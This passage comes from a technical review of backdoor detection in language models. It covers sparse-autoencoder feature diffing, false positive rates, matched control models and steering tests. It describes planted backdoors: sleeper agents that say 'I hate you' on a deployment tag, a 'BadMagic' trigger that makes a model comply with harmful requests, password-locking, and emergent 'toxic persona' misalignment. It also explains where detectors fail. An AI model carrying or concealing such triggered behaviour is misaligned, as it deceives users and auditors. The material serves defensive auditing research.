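The number of runs in which a feature must appear greatly affects how often an auditor discards a real backdoor feature. If the feature turns up in half of all runs, an auditor who requires it in all three of three runs will discard it seven times in eight. Requiring it in at least one of the three reduces that to one time in eight, but leaves many more false alarms to test.

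Gerasimov's team found that although the unstable features did not reappear individually, as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. The dictionaries seem to divide up that region differently each time. An auditor could therefore check whether the candidates from a second run lie in the same region as those from the first, even if none of them match one to one.

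### One concept, several features

Dictionaries also differ in how finely they divide a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for punctuation that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If an auditor compares two dictionaries that differ in this way, one feature seems to have vanished and three new ones seem to have appeared, even though the model has not changed.

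*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes splitting formally. A parent feature has direction $d$ and strength $z$. Its children have the same direction, and each has the parent's strength on its own part of the inputs, so their contributions add up to $z\,d$. This suggests adding up the contributions of candidates that point in nearly the same direction and checking whether the sum matches a feature in the old dictionary.

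The check is harder when the pieces have no recognisable theme. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a case in GPT-2 small where one yes-or-no property of a sentence, the position of a name, was split across at least ten features. Each feature fired on its own small set of prompts, and the sets had no obvious theme.

In a related fault, absorption, a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one can take over its work. A feature for numbers may go silent on dates once the dictionary has a feature for dates. Absorption can imitate the rotation that stage-wise diffing looks for. Suppose "hostile remark" and "the phrase I hate you" have perpendicular directions $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{sp}}$, and that whenever the phrase occurs, the general feature is 1.5 times as strong as the specific one. If the retrained dictionary merges the two on those inputs,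 the specific feature's new direction is

$$\frac{1.5\,d_{\text{gen}}+d_{\text{sp}}}{\sqrt{1.5^2+1^2}},$$

which has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3.25}\approx 0.55$ with the old one. That is well below the 0.7 cut-off in the sleeper agent study. The specific feature would count as sharply turned, and the general one would seem to have weakened on exactly the text that the auditor cares about, though the sum of their contributions is the same as before.

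The review reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%, rising as dictionaries become wider and sparser. The rates depend on three thresholds that researchers set by hand, and nobody has estimated how often the measurement raises a false alarm. Still, the rates suggest that wider dictionaries, which may help to separate polysemantic features, may also leave more gaps in general features.

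## Measuring the false positive rate

A detector's false positive rate depends on whether it classifies features, prompts or whole models. An auditor deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs the rate for whole models, but much of the research reports the rate for features or prompts.

### Features, prompts and models

The invented comparison in the first section flagged one harmless feature in a thousand, a false positive rate of 0.1% per feature. At that rate, with a dictionary of 256,000 features, every clean model would have candidates. An auditor who rejected any model with a candidate would therefore reject every clean model, a false positive rate of 100% per model.

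A false positive rate for prompts is just as hard to convert into one for models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector of triggered prompts on models that have no backdoor. With its threshold set to flag 5% of clean prompts, the detector flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of new clean prompts. That may be acceptable for a filter on incoming prompts. But an auditor who tried 50 clean prompts on each model and rejected it if any of them raised an alarm would reject at least 93% of clean models, assuming the alarms are independent.

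Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a monitor that stops up to 100% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate below 1%. That sensitivity doesn't carry over to an audit where the trigger is unknown, because the auditor has no triggered prompts to give the monitor.

Measuring a false positive rate for models requires training many clean ones. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned 320 clean models from a base model with 270 million parameters, each with its own data and random seed. A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page. A large language model then read the page and judged whether the fine-tune did anything relevant to security beyond its stated purpose. It flagged 7 of the 320 clean models (2.2%), and 40 of 47 models with a backdoor that sends web requests to the wrong host. The 2.2% is a poor guide to the reliability of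 individual lines on those pages, since most of the 80 lines on each page were noise even when the verdict was right.

### A score that cannot exceed 0.40

Kumar reports a false positive rate of zero for the backdoor triggered by the year 2024, counted over prompts. The study compares a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder by scoring how well each one's best feature separates triggered prompts from the rest. The Backdoor Isolation Score is

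$$\text{BIS}=F_1\,(1-\text{FPR}),\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

where FPR is the false positive rate. In principle, a perfect feature scores 1. At layer 18, the main layer in the study, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 in the LoRA model and 0 in the fully retrained one.

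The 0.40 looks mediocre, but it is the highest score the test allows. A feature counts as active on only the 125 prompts where it is strongest, although 500 of the 2,500 contain the trigger. (Of the others, 1,000 are dated 2023 and 1,000 give no year.) If $k$ of the 125 contain the trigger, then precision is $k/125$, recall is $k/500$, and

$$F_1=\frac{2k}{125+500}=\frac{2k}{625}.$$

Since $k$ cannot exceed 125, recall cannot exceed 0.25 and $F_1$ cannot exceed 0.40. There are no false alarms at that maximum, so the score is also 0.40. Counting the strongest 20% of prompts as active would have let a perfect feature score 1.

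Kumar acknowledges that the threshold forces these values, but still lists the feature's 75% miss rate on triggered prompts as a limitation and suggests combining several features to catch more. The test cannot show whether the feature misses any, because a feature that fired on all 500 triggered prompts would get the same recall of 0.25 as one that fired on only 125.

A ceiling on the score also hides differences between configurations. The difference autoencoder reached the maximum of 0.400 in 12 of the 16 combinations of layer, dictionary size and training method. Kumar concludes that any middle-to-late layer works about equally well and that a small dictionary is enough. Both may be true, but tied scores at the maximum are weak evidence for either. The confidence interval of ±0.025 also mostly reflects the ceiling. Kumar computed it by resampling the 2,500 prompts at random, and the number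 of triggered prompts in each sample varies by about 40 either way, which moves the highest possible score by about 0.025.

The crosscoder's score is strangely low, worse than chance. A feature that ignored the trigger would have about 25 triggered prompts among its strongest 125 and score 0.076. Kumar attributes this failure to dilution, meaning the backdoor is a small part of what a crosscoder has to reconstruct. Dilution would explain a score near chance, but not one well below it.

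The published rates suggest another explanation, that the crosscoder's features responded mainly to prompts without a year. The crosscoder did better at layer 26 of the fully retrained model, with a score of 0.235. Its precision there of 0.616 corresponds to 77 triggered prompts out of 125, which leaves 48 false alarms. The reported false positive rate of 0.047 would mean 94 false alarms over all 2,000 untriggered prompts, so Kumar presumably computed it over only the 1,000 dated 2023. If so, the best feature at layer 18 of the LoRA model was strongest on 3 triggered prompts, 3 dated 2023 and 119 with no year. A test set without undated prompts might have given a different result.

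### What a perfect score leaves open

Kumar scored every feature on the test prompts, using labels for which prompts contained the trigger, and reported the score of the best one. Luck cannot explain the result, because the 125 prompts that most strongly activate a feature unrelated to the trigger would essentially never all contain the trigger. But an auditor without the labels would not know which of the 3,840 or 30,720 features to examine.

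The feature may also just detect the year. All 500 triggered prompts contain "Current Year: 2024", while the other 2,000 give the year as 2023 or give no year. A feature for the number 2024 would therefore separate the two groups perfectly, regardless of how the model responded. The test set apparently has no prompts that mention 2024 in another context and none with a third year. Prompts with a third year could have shown whether the feature responds to 2024 or to any year other than 2023.

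A difference autoencoder captures only what fine-tuning changed, so a feature for 2024 has to reflect some change in how the model handles the year, but harmless training could also cause such a change. If Kumar had fine-tuned a second model on the same 5,000 prompts with only safe code, its difference autoencoder might have learned a similar feature. The study didn't include such a model, or any other fine-tune without a backdoor, so its false positive rate of zero applies only to clean prompts given to a backdoored model.

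Fine-tuning also changed the model's behaviour on untriggered prompts. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both 2023 and 2024 prompts. Full retraining raised this to 100% for 2024 and lowered it to 0% for 2023, so the model learned to write safe code for 2023 as well as unsafe code for 2024. Kumar describes the backdoor as a shift that occurs only on triggered prompts, which omits the change on 2023 prompts.

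Kumar did not steer with the feature, and a separation score cannot replace steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores computed from a model's activations and outputs on a set of prompts do not, in general, determine the effect of editing a feature. The edit can push the activation in a direction that none of the prompts covered, and the scores contain no information about how the model responds there.

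In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a standard importance score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was selected for its contrast, but on average, features chosen by their estimated effect also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation.

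### Four kinds of comparison model

A feature that differs between a suspect model and its base model may have changed because of the backdoor, because of the training text, or because fine-tuning changes many features anyway. Running the same search on models without a backdoor helps to separate these causes. The table lists such models from the least to the most strict comparison.

| Comparison model | False alarms it can expose |
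|---|---|
| The same model twice | Differences that the method invents |
| An unrelated harmless fine-tune | Features that change under almost any fine-tuning |
| A matched control | Features that change because the training prompts contained the trigger |
| A harmless fine-tune on the backdoor's own subject | Features for the topic or vocabulary of the hidden behaviour |

Comparing a model with itself is the easiest test to pass, as the run of Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama showed.

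An unrelated harmless fine-tune is more informative because fine-tunes of the same base model have a lot in common. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored each token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight changes act on it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score is unrelated to a backdoor. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average over several clean fine-tunes. The method identified the trigger in all three test cases with this correction and in none without it.

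The clean models need to be trained similarly to the suspect model. Khilar's detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5% and 6% above the threshold, which had been set using models trained at the normal rate. Rescaling every model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are too few to show that rescaling solves the problem. An outside auditor could get similar false alarms, because they usually have to guess the suspect model's training settings.

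Bulut used clean fine-tunes in a similar way. Half of the lines in the one-page summary show how far a change stands out from 22 clean models and how many of them share it. In one backdoored model, the line that revealed the backdoor stood out by 9.9 standard deviations. But when Bulut compared the clean models with one another, the most unusual line of this kind in each model scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The backdoor therefore could not be identified by the size of the change alone, and the reader had to notice which word had changed and where.

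A matched control is a model trained on the same prompts as the suspect model, including the trigger, but with different answers. TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting backdoors, does something similar, as some of its clean models were trained on data containing the trigger but did not learn to react to it. Anthropic's baseline without a sleeper agent comes close to a matched control. It kept the sleeper text but used a model that had not been trained on that text.

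A matched control does not learn the backdoor's answers, though. If a method flags a feature for whales in a model that secretly steers conversations towards whales, the control will probably lack that feature, but so would almost any model not trained to talk about whales. The strictest comparison is a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they did not test such models, and that the methods they studied would probably flag the same words in them.

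Bulut came closer to a strict test. The main backdoor replaces the ending ".test" in a web address with ".invalid". Bulut trained 640 clean models on tasks that openly asked for ".invalid" addresses, so their answers used the word as often as a backdoored model's training answers did. The reviewer flagged only five of these models. However, a comparison model is a strict test only if training changed it, and these models had nothing new to learn because the base model already wrote ".invalid" addresses whenever a task asked for them. The word appeared on just 2 of 736 pages from such models.

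In another experiment, Bulut told the reviewer that the customer had asked for addresses to change to ".invalid". The reviewer then flagged one of the 47 backdoored models instead of 40, although the weights were the same. At this level of strictness, an auditor has to know what the fine-tune was for, because the same change can be a backdoor in one model and a requested feature in another.

### What the matched controls exposed

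Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B and trained a matched control for each. They trained the third backdoor twice, once with LoRA and once by retraining all the weights.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
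| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| "BadMagic" (full) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The control for the Musk backdoor learned neutral answers to the same questions, so it discusses him as often as the backdoored model does. The control for "BadMagic" learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the word.

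The team translated each model's weight changes into a ranked list of 72,558 words. One version of the method looks at what the changed weights write, and should put words for the hidden behaviour near the top. Another looks at what they have learned to read, and should find the trigger. The table gives the best position of any relevant word, with 1 at the top of the list, for one method of each kind. (A later section compares the methods themselves.)

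| Backdoor | Behaviour: backdoored model | Behaviour: control | Trigger: backdoored model | Trigger: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, full | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

Four backdoors easily pass the test for behaviour. "Hate" ranks second on the word list for the "I hate you" model but far down the list for its control, so the method found something that training on the same prompts does not produce.

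The method fails the comparison with the control on the LoRA model trained on harmful requests. No particular word marks this model's hidden behaviour, so the team looked for refusal words that it had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". One of these ranked first on its list, but a refusal word also ranked second for the control. Both models' training included refusing harmful requests, and the method detected that training rather than the backdoor, which makes one of them stop refusing when the prompt contains "BadMagic".

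In the fully retrained version, the positions are 7 and 44, a small gap for a list of this length. The team trained only one model of each kind and did not measure how much the positions vary between training runs. A third method, which compares the two models' output probabilities, ranked a refusal word 5th for the control and 895th for the backdoored model, so an auditor relying on it would have been more suspicious of the harmless model.

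The other apparent detection, the high ranking of trigger words, also appeared in the controls because they had learned to recognize the same words. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, and the controls gave almost identical rankings. Chance cannot explain these rankings, since random directions ranked the same words between about 4,400th and 19,400th.

Khilar found a similar case by accident when one attempt to disguise a backdoor destroyed it. The model no longer reacted to the trigger, but the search still returned the trigger as its top result.

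None of these methods uses a feature dictionary, but candidate features have the same problem. A crosscoder or difference autoencoder trained on a matched control could learn a feature for the trigger just as easily. Of the published backdoor studies that propose features, Kumar's would benefit most from a comparison with a matched control, because it would need only one more fine-tune of a small model.

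### How many clean models it takes

Six controls can reveal false alarms but are too few to measure how often they occur. If an auditor investigated every model with a trigger-like word among its first ten, four of the six controls would be false alarms. Even a rule that flagged none of the six could have a false positive rate as high as 39%.

In general, if a method raises no alarms on $n$ clean models, the upper limit of its false positive rate, at 95% confidence, is the $\alpha$ for which

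$$(1-\alpha)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the false positive rate is below 5% requires at least 59 clean models, even if none of them triggers an alarm. Bulut tested 320 clean models, got 7 false alarms, and could put an upper limit of 4.07% on the rate. Training and checking all 1,520 models in that study took 38.5 hours on one workstation, which was feasible only because the base model was tiny. Nobody is likely to train 59 matched clean models with 70 billion parameters each just to test one detector.

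A false positive rate measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one. Bulut also tested a simple script that looked for new words in web addresses. With a threshold fixed in advance, it flagged 26 of the 320 clean models, or 8%. On a base model with one billion parameters, the same script and threshold flagged 17 of 27 clean models, or 63%. The language model that read the pages raised no false alarms on those 27, though a sample that small is consistent with a rate of up to 10%.

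### Testing thousands of features at once

If an auditor tests 30,720 features for a response to a trigger at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,536 will pass by chance even if none of them is related to the trigger.

On Kumar's score, a single unrelated feature would get about 0.076. The best of 30,720 unrelated features would get about 0.13, because its strongest 125 prompts would include about 43 triggered ones instead of the 25 expected for a single feature. An auditor should therefore compare a dictionary's best score with 0.13, not with 0.076 or zero. The difference autoencoder's 0.40 is still far above 0.13, as is the crosscoder's 0.235 at layer 26.

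The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature would then need a p-value (the probability that an unrelated feature would do at least as well) below $0.05/30{,}720\approx 1.6\times10^{-6}$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it can discard real features with modest effects.

An auditor who can afford to test a few false candidates may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features selected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $k$ for which

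$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms the auditor will accept. It then selects the first $k$ features. With $q=0.1$ and 30,720 features, 40 features would pass if the fortieth had a p-value of at most 0.00013. About $30{,}720\times0.00013=4$ unrelated features would do that well by luck, which is 10% of 40.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a different method with the same goal. For every feature, the method creates a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label being predicted. A statistical model then uses both to predict the label. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights that the statistical model gives to feature $j$ and its knockoff, the feature's score is

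$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j| .$$

An unrelated feature is as likely to do worse than its knockoff as better, so the number of features with scores below $-t$ estimates how many unrelated features have scores above $t$.

Enkhbayar tested whether 512 features of a small language model were related to a film review being positive, and kept 129, with a target of 10% false positives among those kept. That would be about 13 features, but the guarantee covers only the average over many analyses, not any particular list. The guarantee also depends on approximating the feature strengths with a bell curve, which fits poorly when most strengths are zero.

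This method would be difficult to use on a backdoor. Enkhbayar began with 32,768 features and kept only the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more examples than features. That step would probably remove a feature that fires only on a rare trigger. The method also needs labels, which an auditor would not have without knowing the trigger.

Khilar's approach suits an auditor better. It compares the suspect's highest token score with the highest token score from each comparison of clean models. An auditor with 19 harmless fine-tunes can do the same with features by recording the highest score that any feature reaches in each. A clean suspect with the same training recipe has a one in twenty chance of beating all 19. Flagging only suspects that do so therefore gives a false positive rate of 5% for whole models, however many features there are and however strongly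 they correlate.

All of these corrections address chance results. A feature that changed because the training prompts contained "2024" is not a chance result, so it would pass even the strictest correction every time the experiment was repeated. Only a suitable comparison model can rule it out. For the last method, that means matched controls for the 19 models, which require the training prompts.

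### Why most alarms may be false

Even a detector with a fairly low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 1% have a backdoor, with a detector that has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. It catches 9 of the 10 backdoored models and also flags about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of the roughly 59 alarms are real.

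If $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $s$ the sensitivity and $\alpha$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

| Backdoored models | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real alarms per 1,000 models | False alarms per 1,000 models | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
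| 1% | 85% (Bulut) | 2.2% (Bulut) | 8.5 | 21.7 | 28% |
| 1% | 85% (Bulut) | 4.07% (Bulut's upper limit) | 8.5 | 40.3 | 17% |

The 1% backdoor rate is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on it. If the rate were 0.1%, 98% of the alarms would be false. The detector is more useful for clearing models than for flagging them. In the first row, about 941 models raise no alarm and only one of them has a backdoor, so the risk for an unflagged model falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

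If 1% of models have backdoors and the detector catches 90% of them, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be real. Demonstrating a rate that low would require testing roughly 330 clean models without a single alarm.

A second test is an easier way to improve these odds. If another detector with the same error rates, but independent errors, examined the 59 flagged models, it would flag about 8 of the 9 backdoored models and 2 or 3 of the 50 clean ones. About 77% of the remaining alarms would then be real.

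The hard part is making the second test independent of the first. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed again, every verdict stayed the same. Of the seven clean models that had been wrongly flagged, five were flagged again when the reviewer received a different description of the fine-tune's purpose. Something on those pages looked suspicious, and rereading them didn't change that. A useful second test has to rely on different evidence. Two methods that both measure how much a feature changed would probably be misled by the same artefacts, whereas an intervention tests what the feature does.

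## Steering a candidate feature to test whether it causes the behaviour

Comparing models narrows a dictionary to a list of candidate features, but finding out whether any of them produces the hidden behaviour requires an intervention, usually steering. Researchers can strengthen a feature on clean prompts, which lack the trigger, to test whether this induces the behaviour, and weaken or remove it on triggered prompts to test whether this mitigates the behaviour.

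### The procedure

1. Choose the layer to change, normally the one whose activations the dictionary was built from.
2. Choose the token positions, normally every token of the prompt and the answer.
3. Choose a strength that is large enough to matter but leaves the model able to write.
4. Run clean prompts with the feature added and again without it, and count how often the hidden behaviour appears.
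5. Run triggered prompts with the feature subtracted or held at zero and again unchanged, and count again.

If $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, the two scores are

$$\text{induction}=r_{\text{clean}}^{\text{steered}}-r_{\text{clean}}^{\text{unsteered}},\qquad \text{mitigation}=r_{\text{trig}}^{\text{unsteered}}-r_{\text{trig}}^{\text{steered}}.$$

An auditor who does not know the trigger can only run step 4, and has to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appears.

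Whether steering produces the behaviour can depend on which layer and component is steered. Antoun and colleagues trained dictionaries on three parts of layer 15 in their language-switching model: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. All three contained features that perfectly separated triggered prompts from the rest. But strengthening residual-stream features on clean prompts produced French up to 89% of the time, compared with at most 2% for the other two. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight chat models at several depths. Every feature that made a model misbehave came from the middle layers.

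Steering at a single token often fails because a model reads the same information from several tokens. *Many Are My Names*, a 2026 study of the characters that chat models adopt, gives this as one reason for not relying on removal: a behaviour removed at one position can return from another. (*Many Are My Names* (2026) also reports that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour known to depend on it.)

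### Adding and clamping

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction $d$ to the activation $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha d .$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Steering shifts the activation at every token by the same amount, whether or not the feature was active there.

Clamping sets the feature to a fixed strength $c$ instead. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the steps: encode the activation, overwrite the chosen strength, decode, and optionally add back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. With that remainder added back, everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

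$$h'=h+\left(c-f_i(h)\right)d_i .$$

Setting $c=0$ removes the feature. To strengthen it, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) set $c$ to one or two times the feature's average strength on cases where the model had correctly detected the condition of interest. The equivalent for a backdoor would be the feature's average strength on triggered prompts, but measuring that requires knowing the trigger.

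Subtracting and clamping can have quite different effects. The two-dimensional example from the first section had an activation $(5,4)$, made of "code" at strength 2 and "2024" at strength 5. Clamping "2024" to zero gives $(2,0)$, leaving only "code", and subtracting five times the "2024" direction gives the same result. If "2024" instead has a strength of only 1 on some token, the activation is $(2.6,0.8)$. Clamping still gives $(2,0)$, but subtracting five times the direction gives $(-0.4,-3.2)$. No combination of positive strengths in that dictionary produces this point, and the model may never have encountered anything like it. The model's output may then be poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

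Leaving out the remainder can destroy the backdoor before any feature is changed. Antoun and colleagues replaced activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, so they first checked that the behaviour survived with every feature still in place. They accepted a mitigation result only if at least half of the triggered answers in this check were still in the target language. In their main comparison, four of the eight residual-stream runs failed, with French or German in only 0% to 33% of the answers. Without the check, those runs would have looked like successful mitigation.

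### How hard to push

Activations differ in size between models and layers, so a value of $\alpha$ means little on its own. Wang and colleagues expressed strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at the layer they steered. They first used 0.4 for every feature. For the most promising features, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

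A limit of this kind is necessary because strong steering damages the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison of steering methods in which, for every method, the model followed instructions less well as steering strength increased. This damage can also be mistaken for success, because a model that writes nonsense no longer gives harmful instructions, and a grader that looks only for harmful instructions will record perfect mitigation.

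Steering a feature too weakly can produce a false negative. Antoun and colleagues steered each feature at 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 times its estimated maximum strength on clean prompts. That works for a feature that sometimes fires on ordinary text. But a feature that fires only on the trigger has a maximum near zero on clean prompts, so even four times that maximum may be too weak to test it. This could explain why some of the perfect detectors failed to induce French, though not why removing them also had no effect. Scaling by the feature's strength on triggered prompts would avoid the problem.

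### What induction and mitigation show

Inducing the behaviour by adding a feature suggests that the feature is sufficient for it, and mitigating the behaviour by removing the feature suggests that the feature is necessary. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this pair of tests to a 2024 study of refusals. In that study, removing one direction stopped a model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse.

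Both conclusions hold only under the conditions of the test. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that another feature might take over on different prompts, so a feature that was necessary in the test may not be necessary elsewhere. Steering that induces the behaviour may also bypass the computation that normally activates the feature, in which case it does not show that the trigger works through that feature.

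The results often disagree, as these examples from Antoun and colleagues show. Each row uses residual-stream features of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Features | Target language on clean prompts, feature added | Target language on triggered prompts, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| French trigger, layer 15 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
| German trigger, layer 15 | 0% | 92% → 0% |
| French trigger, layer 31 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

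The French features at layer 15 pass both tests, but those at layer 31, the model's last layer, fail both. This fits the team's view that the layer 31 features reflect the output language after the model has already selected it.

The German features are necessary but not sufficient. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for a single added direction to make it write German. Another of their results counts against this explanation: in a dictionary trained without any triggered text, a single feature at the same layer made the model write German on 93% of clean prompts. A better explanation might be that the German trigger's features encode that a trigger is present but not which language to use. The feature that best detected the German trigger was also the best detector of the French one.

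The opposite pattern, induction without mitigation, is common when several features support the same behaviour. For example, strengthening only the sleeper agent's feature for noting the tag produced "I hate you", but stopping the behaviour required clamping at least ten features. If steering one feature fails to mitigate the behaviour, that feature may still be a cause.

### Ranking by shift, then steering

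Wang and colleagues show how to combine a feature ranking with steering. But the emergent misalignment they studied in GPT-4o is a broad change in behaviour with no trigger, so their results do not show that the procedure finds backdoors.

The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of their 1,000 top-ranked features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tuned the steering strength for each and narrowed these to 10. Subtracting any of the 10 could also suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

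According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which summarises the study, subtracting the toxic persona feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Some steered answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly.

Wang and colleagues number their features by rank, so we can see how well the shift predicted control. The final ten ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. A shortlist of the top ten would have included only one of them, and the top hundred would have included four.

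Vetter and colleagues found the same weakness in open-weight models. They compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would largely cancel out. From the 200 features with the largest shifts in each direction, they chose about 30 per model whose labels sounded relevant. About 20% of these candidates induced misalignment, but a larger shift did not mean a larger effect. The features best at inducing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it. In two of the four models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the top inducer did not suppress misalignment consistently.

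In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature for jailbreak personas produced misaligned answers to 62% of the test questions, while fine-tuning had produced them for at most 35%. Steering can therefore produce a behaviour more often than fine-tuning did. A high rate under steering shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on it.

Features that fine-tuning weakened need to be strengthened instead. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose strength had fallen most in the GPT-4o experiments. Restoring the one that had fallen furthest, a feature for the ordinary assistant persona, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models and left the answers coherent. Many of the features that reduced misalignment when restored caused little misalignment when subtracted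 from the original model, so an auditor who looked only for features that induce the behaviour would have missed them.

### A better shortlist

Two members of Wang's team later proposed choosing candidates by their estimated effect on the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from an answer that shows the behaviour and ask how much less likely it would become if a feature's direction returned to its average level. Running the model once per feature would cost too much, so they estimate the change in the loss $L$ from its gradient:

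$$\delta_i=-\left(g\cdot d_i\right)\left((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\right).$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. Suppose one feature is 6 above its average and has a gradient of −0.01 along its direction, while another is 1 above its average and has a gradient of −0.5. Their scores are 0.06 and 0.5, so the second feature ranks higher even though it is much closer to its average. The team then subtracts each feature's score on a normal answer to the same prompt.

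Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by shift, using 35 pairs of misaligned and normal answers from a model trained on bad health advice. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by shift to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once.

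The method needs only one model, but it needs examples of the behaviour, and getting these for a backdoor usually requires knowing the trigger. Attribution also cannot replace steering. Antoun and colleagues used a similar gradient score, which ranked the two leading layer-31 features in the table above among the top 20 on 92% of prompts, but neither adding nor removing those features controlled the language.

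Wang and colleagues also tried ranking features without the test questions, using how much each feature shifted on examples from the fine-tuning data, averaged over nine models. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, although two of the original ten fell outside the first 1,000. This method would help a company draw up a shortlist when checking its own training run. Steering would still require prompts that reveal the behaviour and a way to grade it. The team acknowledges that its own audit was easy in this respect because it already knew what the misbehaviour looked like.

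### Five features from three backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues applied ranking and steering to actual backdoors. They trained seven in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and used three to choose features:

- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests when the trigger is present.
- Watching: the trigger makes the model reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- Password-locking: the model refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.

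The team tested whether those features would also work on the other four backdoors. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, and another makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. The last two make it misjudge whether a review is positive or negative. The team planted one of these sentiment backdoors by fine-tuning and the other with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly.

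Each source backdoor had a top-ten list of features, based on 100 triggered prompts. The team took the five features that appeared on at least two of these lists and steered with each one separately, subtracting it on triggered prompts and adding it on clean ones. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage reduction in the attack's success on triggered prompts (mitigation), and the second is the percentage of clean prompts on which the target behaviour appeared (induction).

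| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, weight-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
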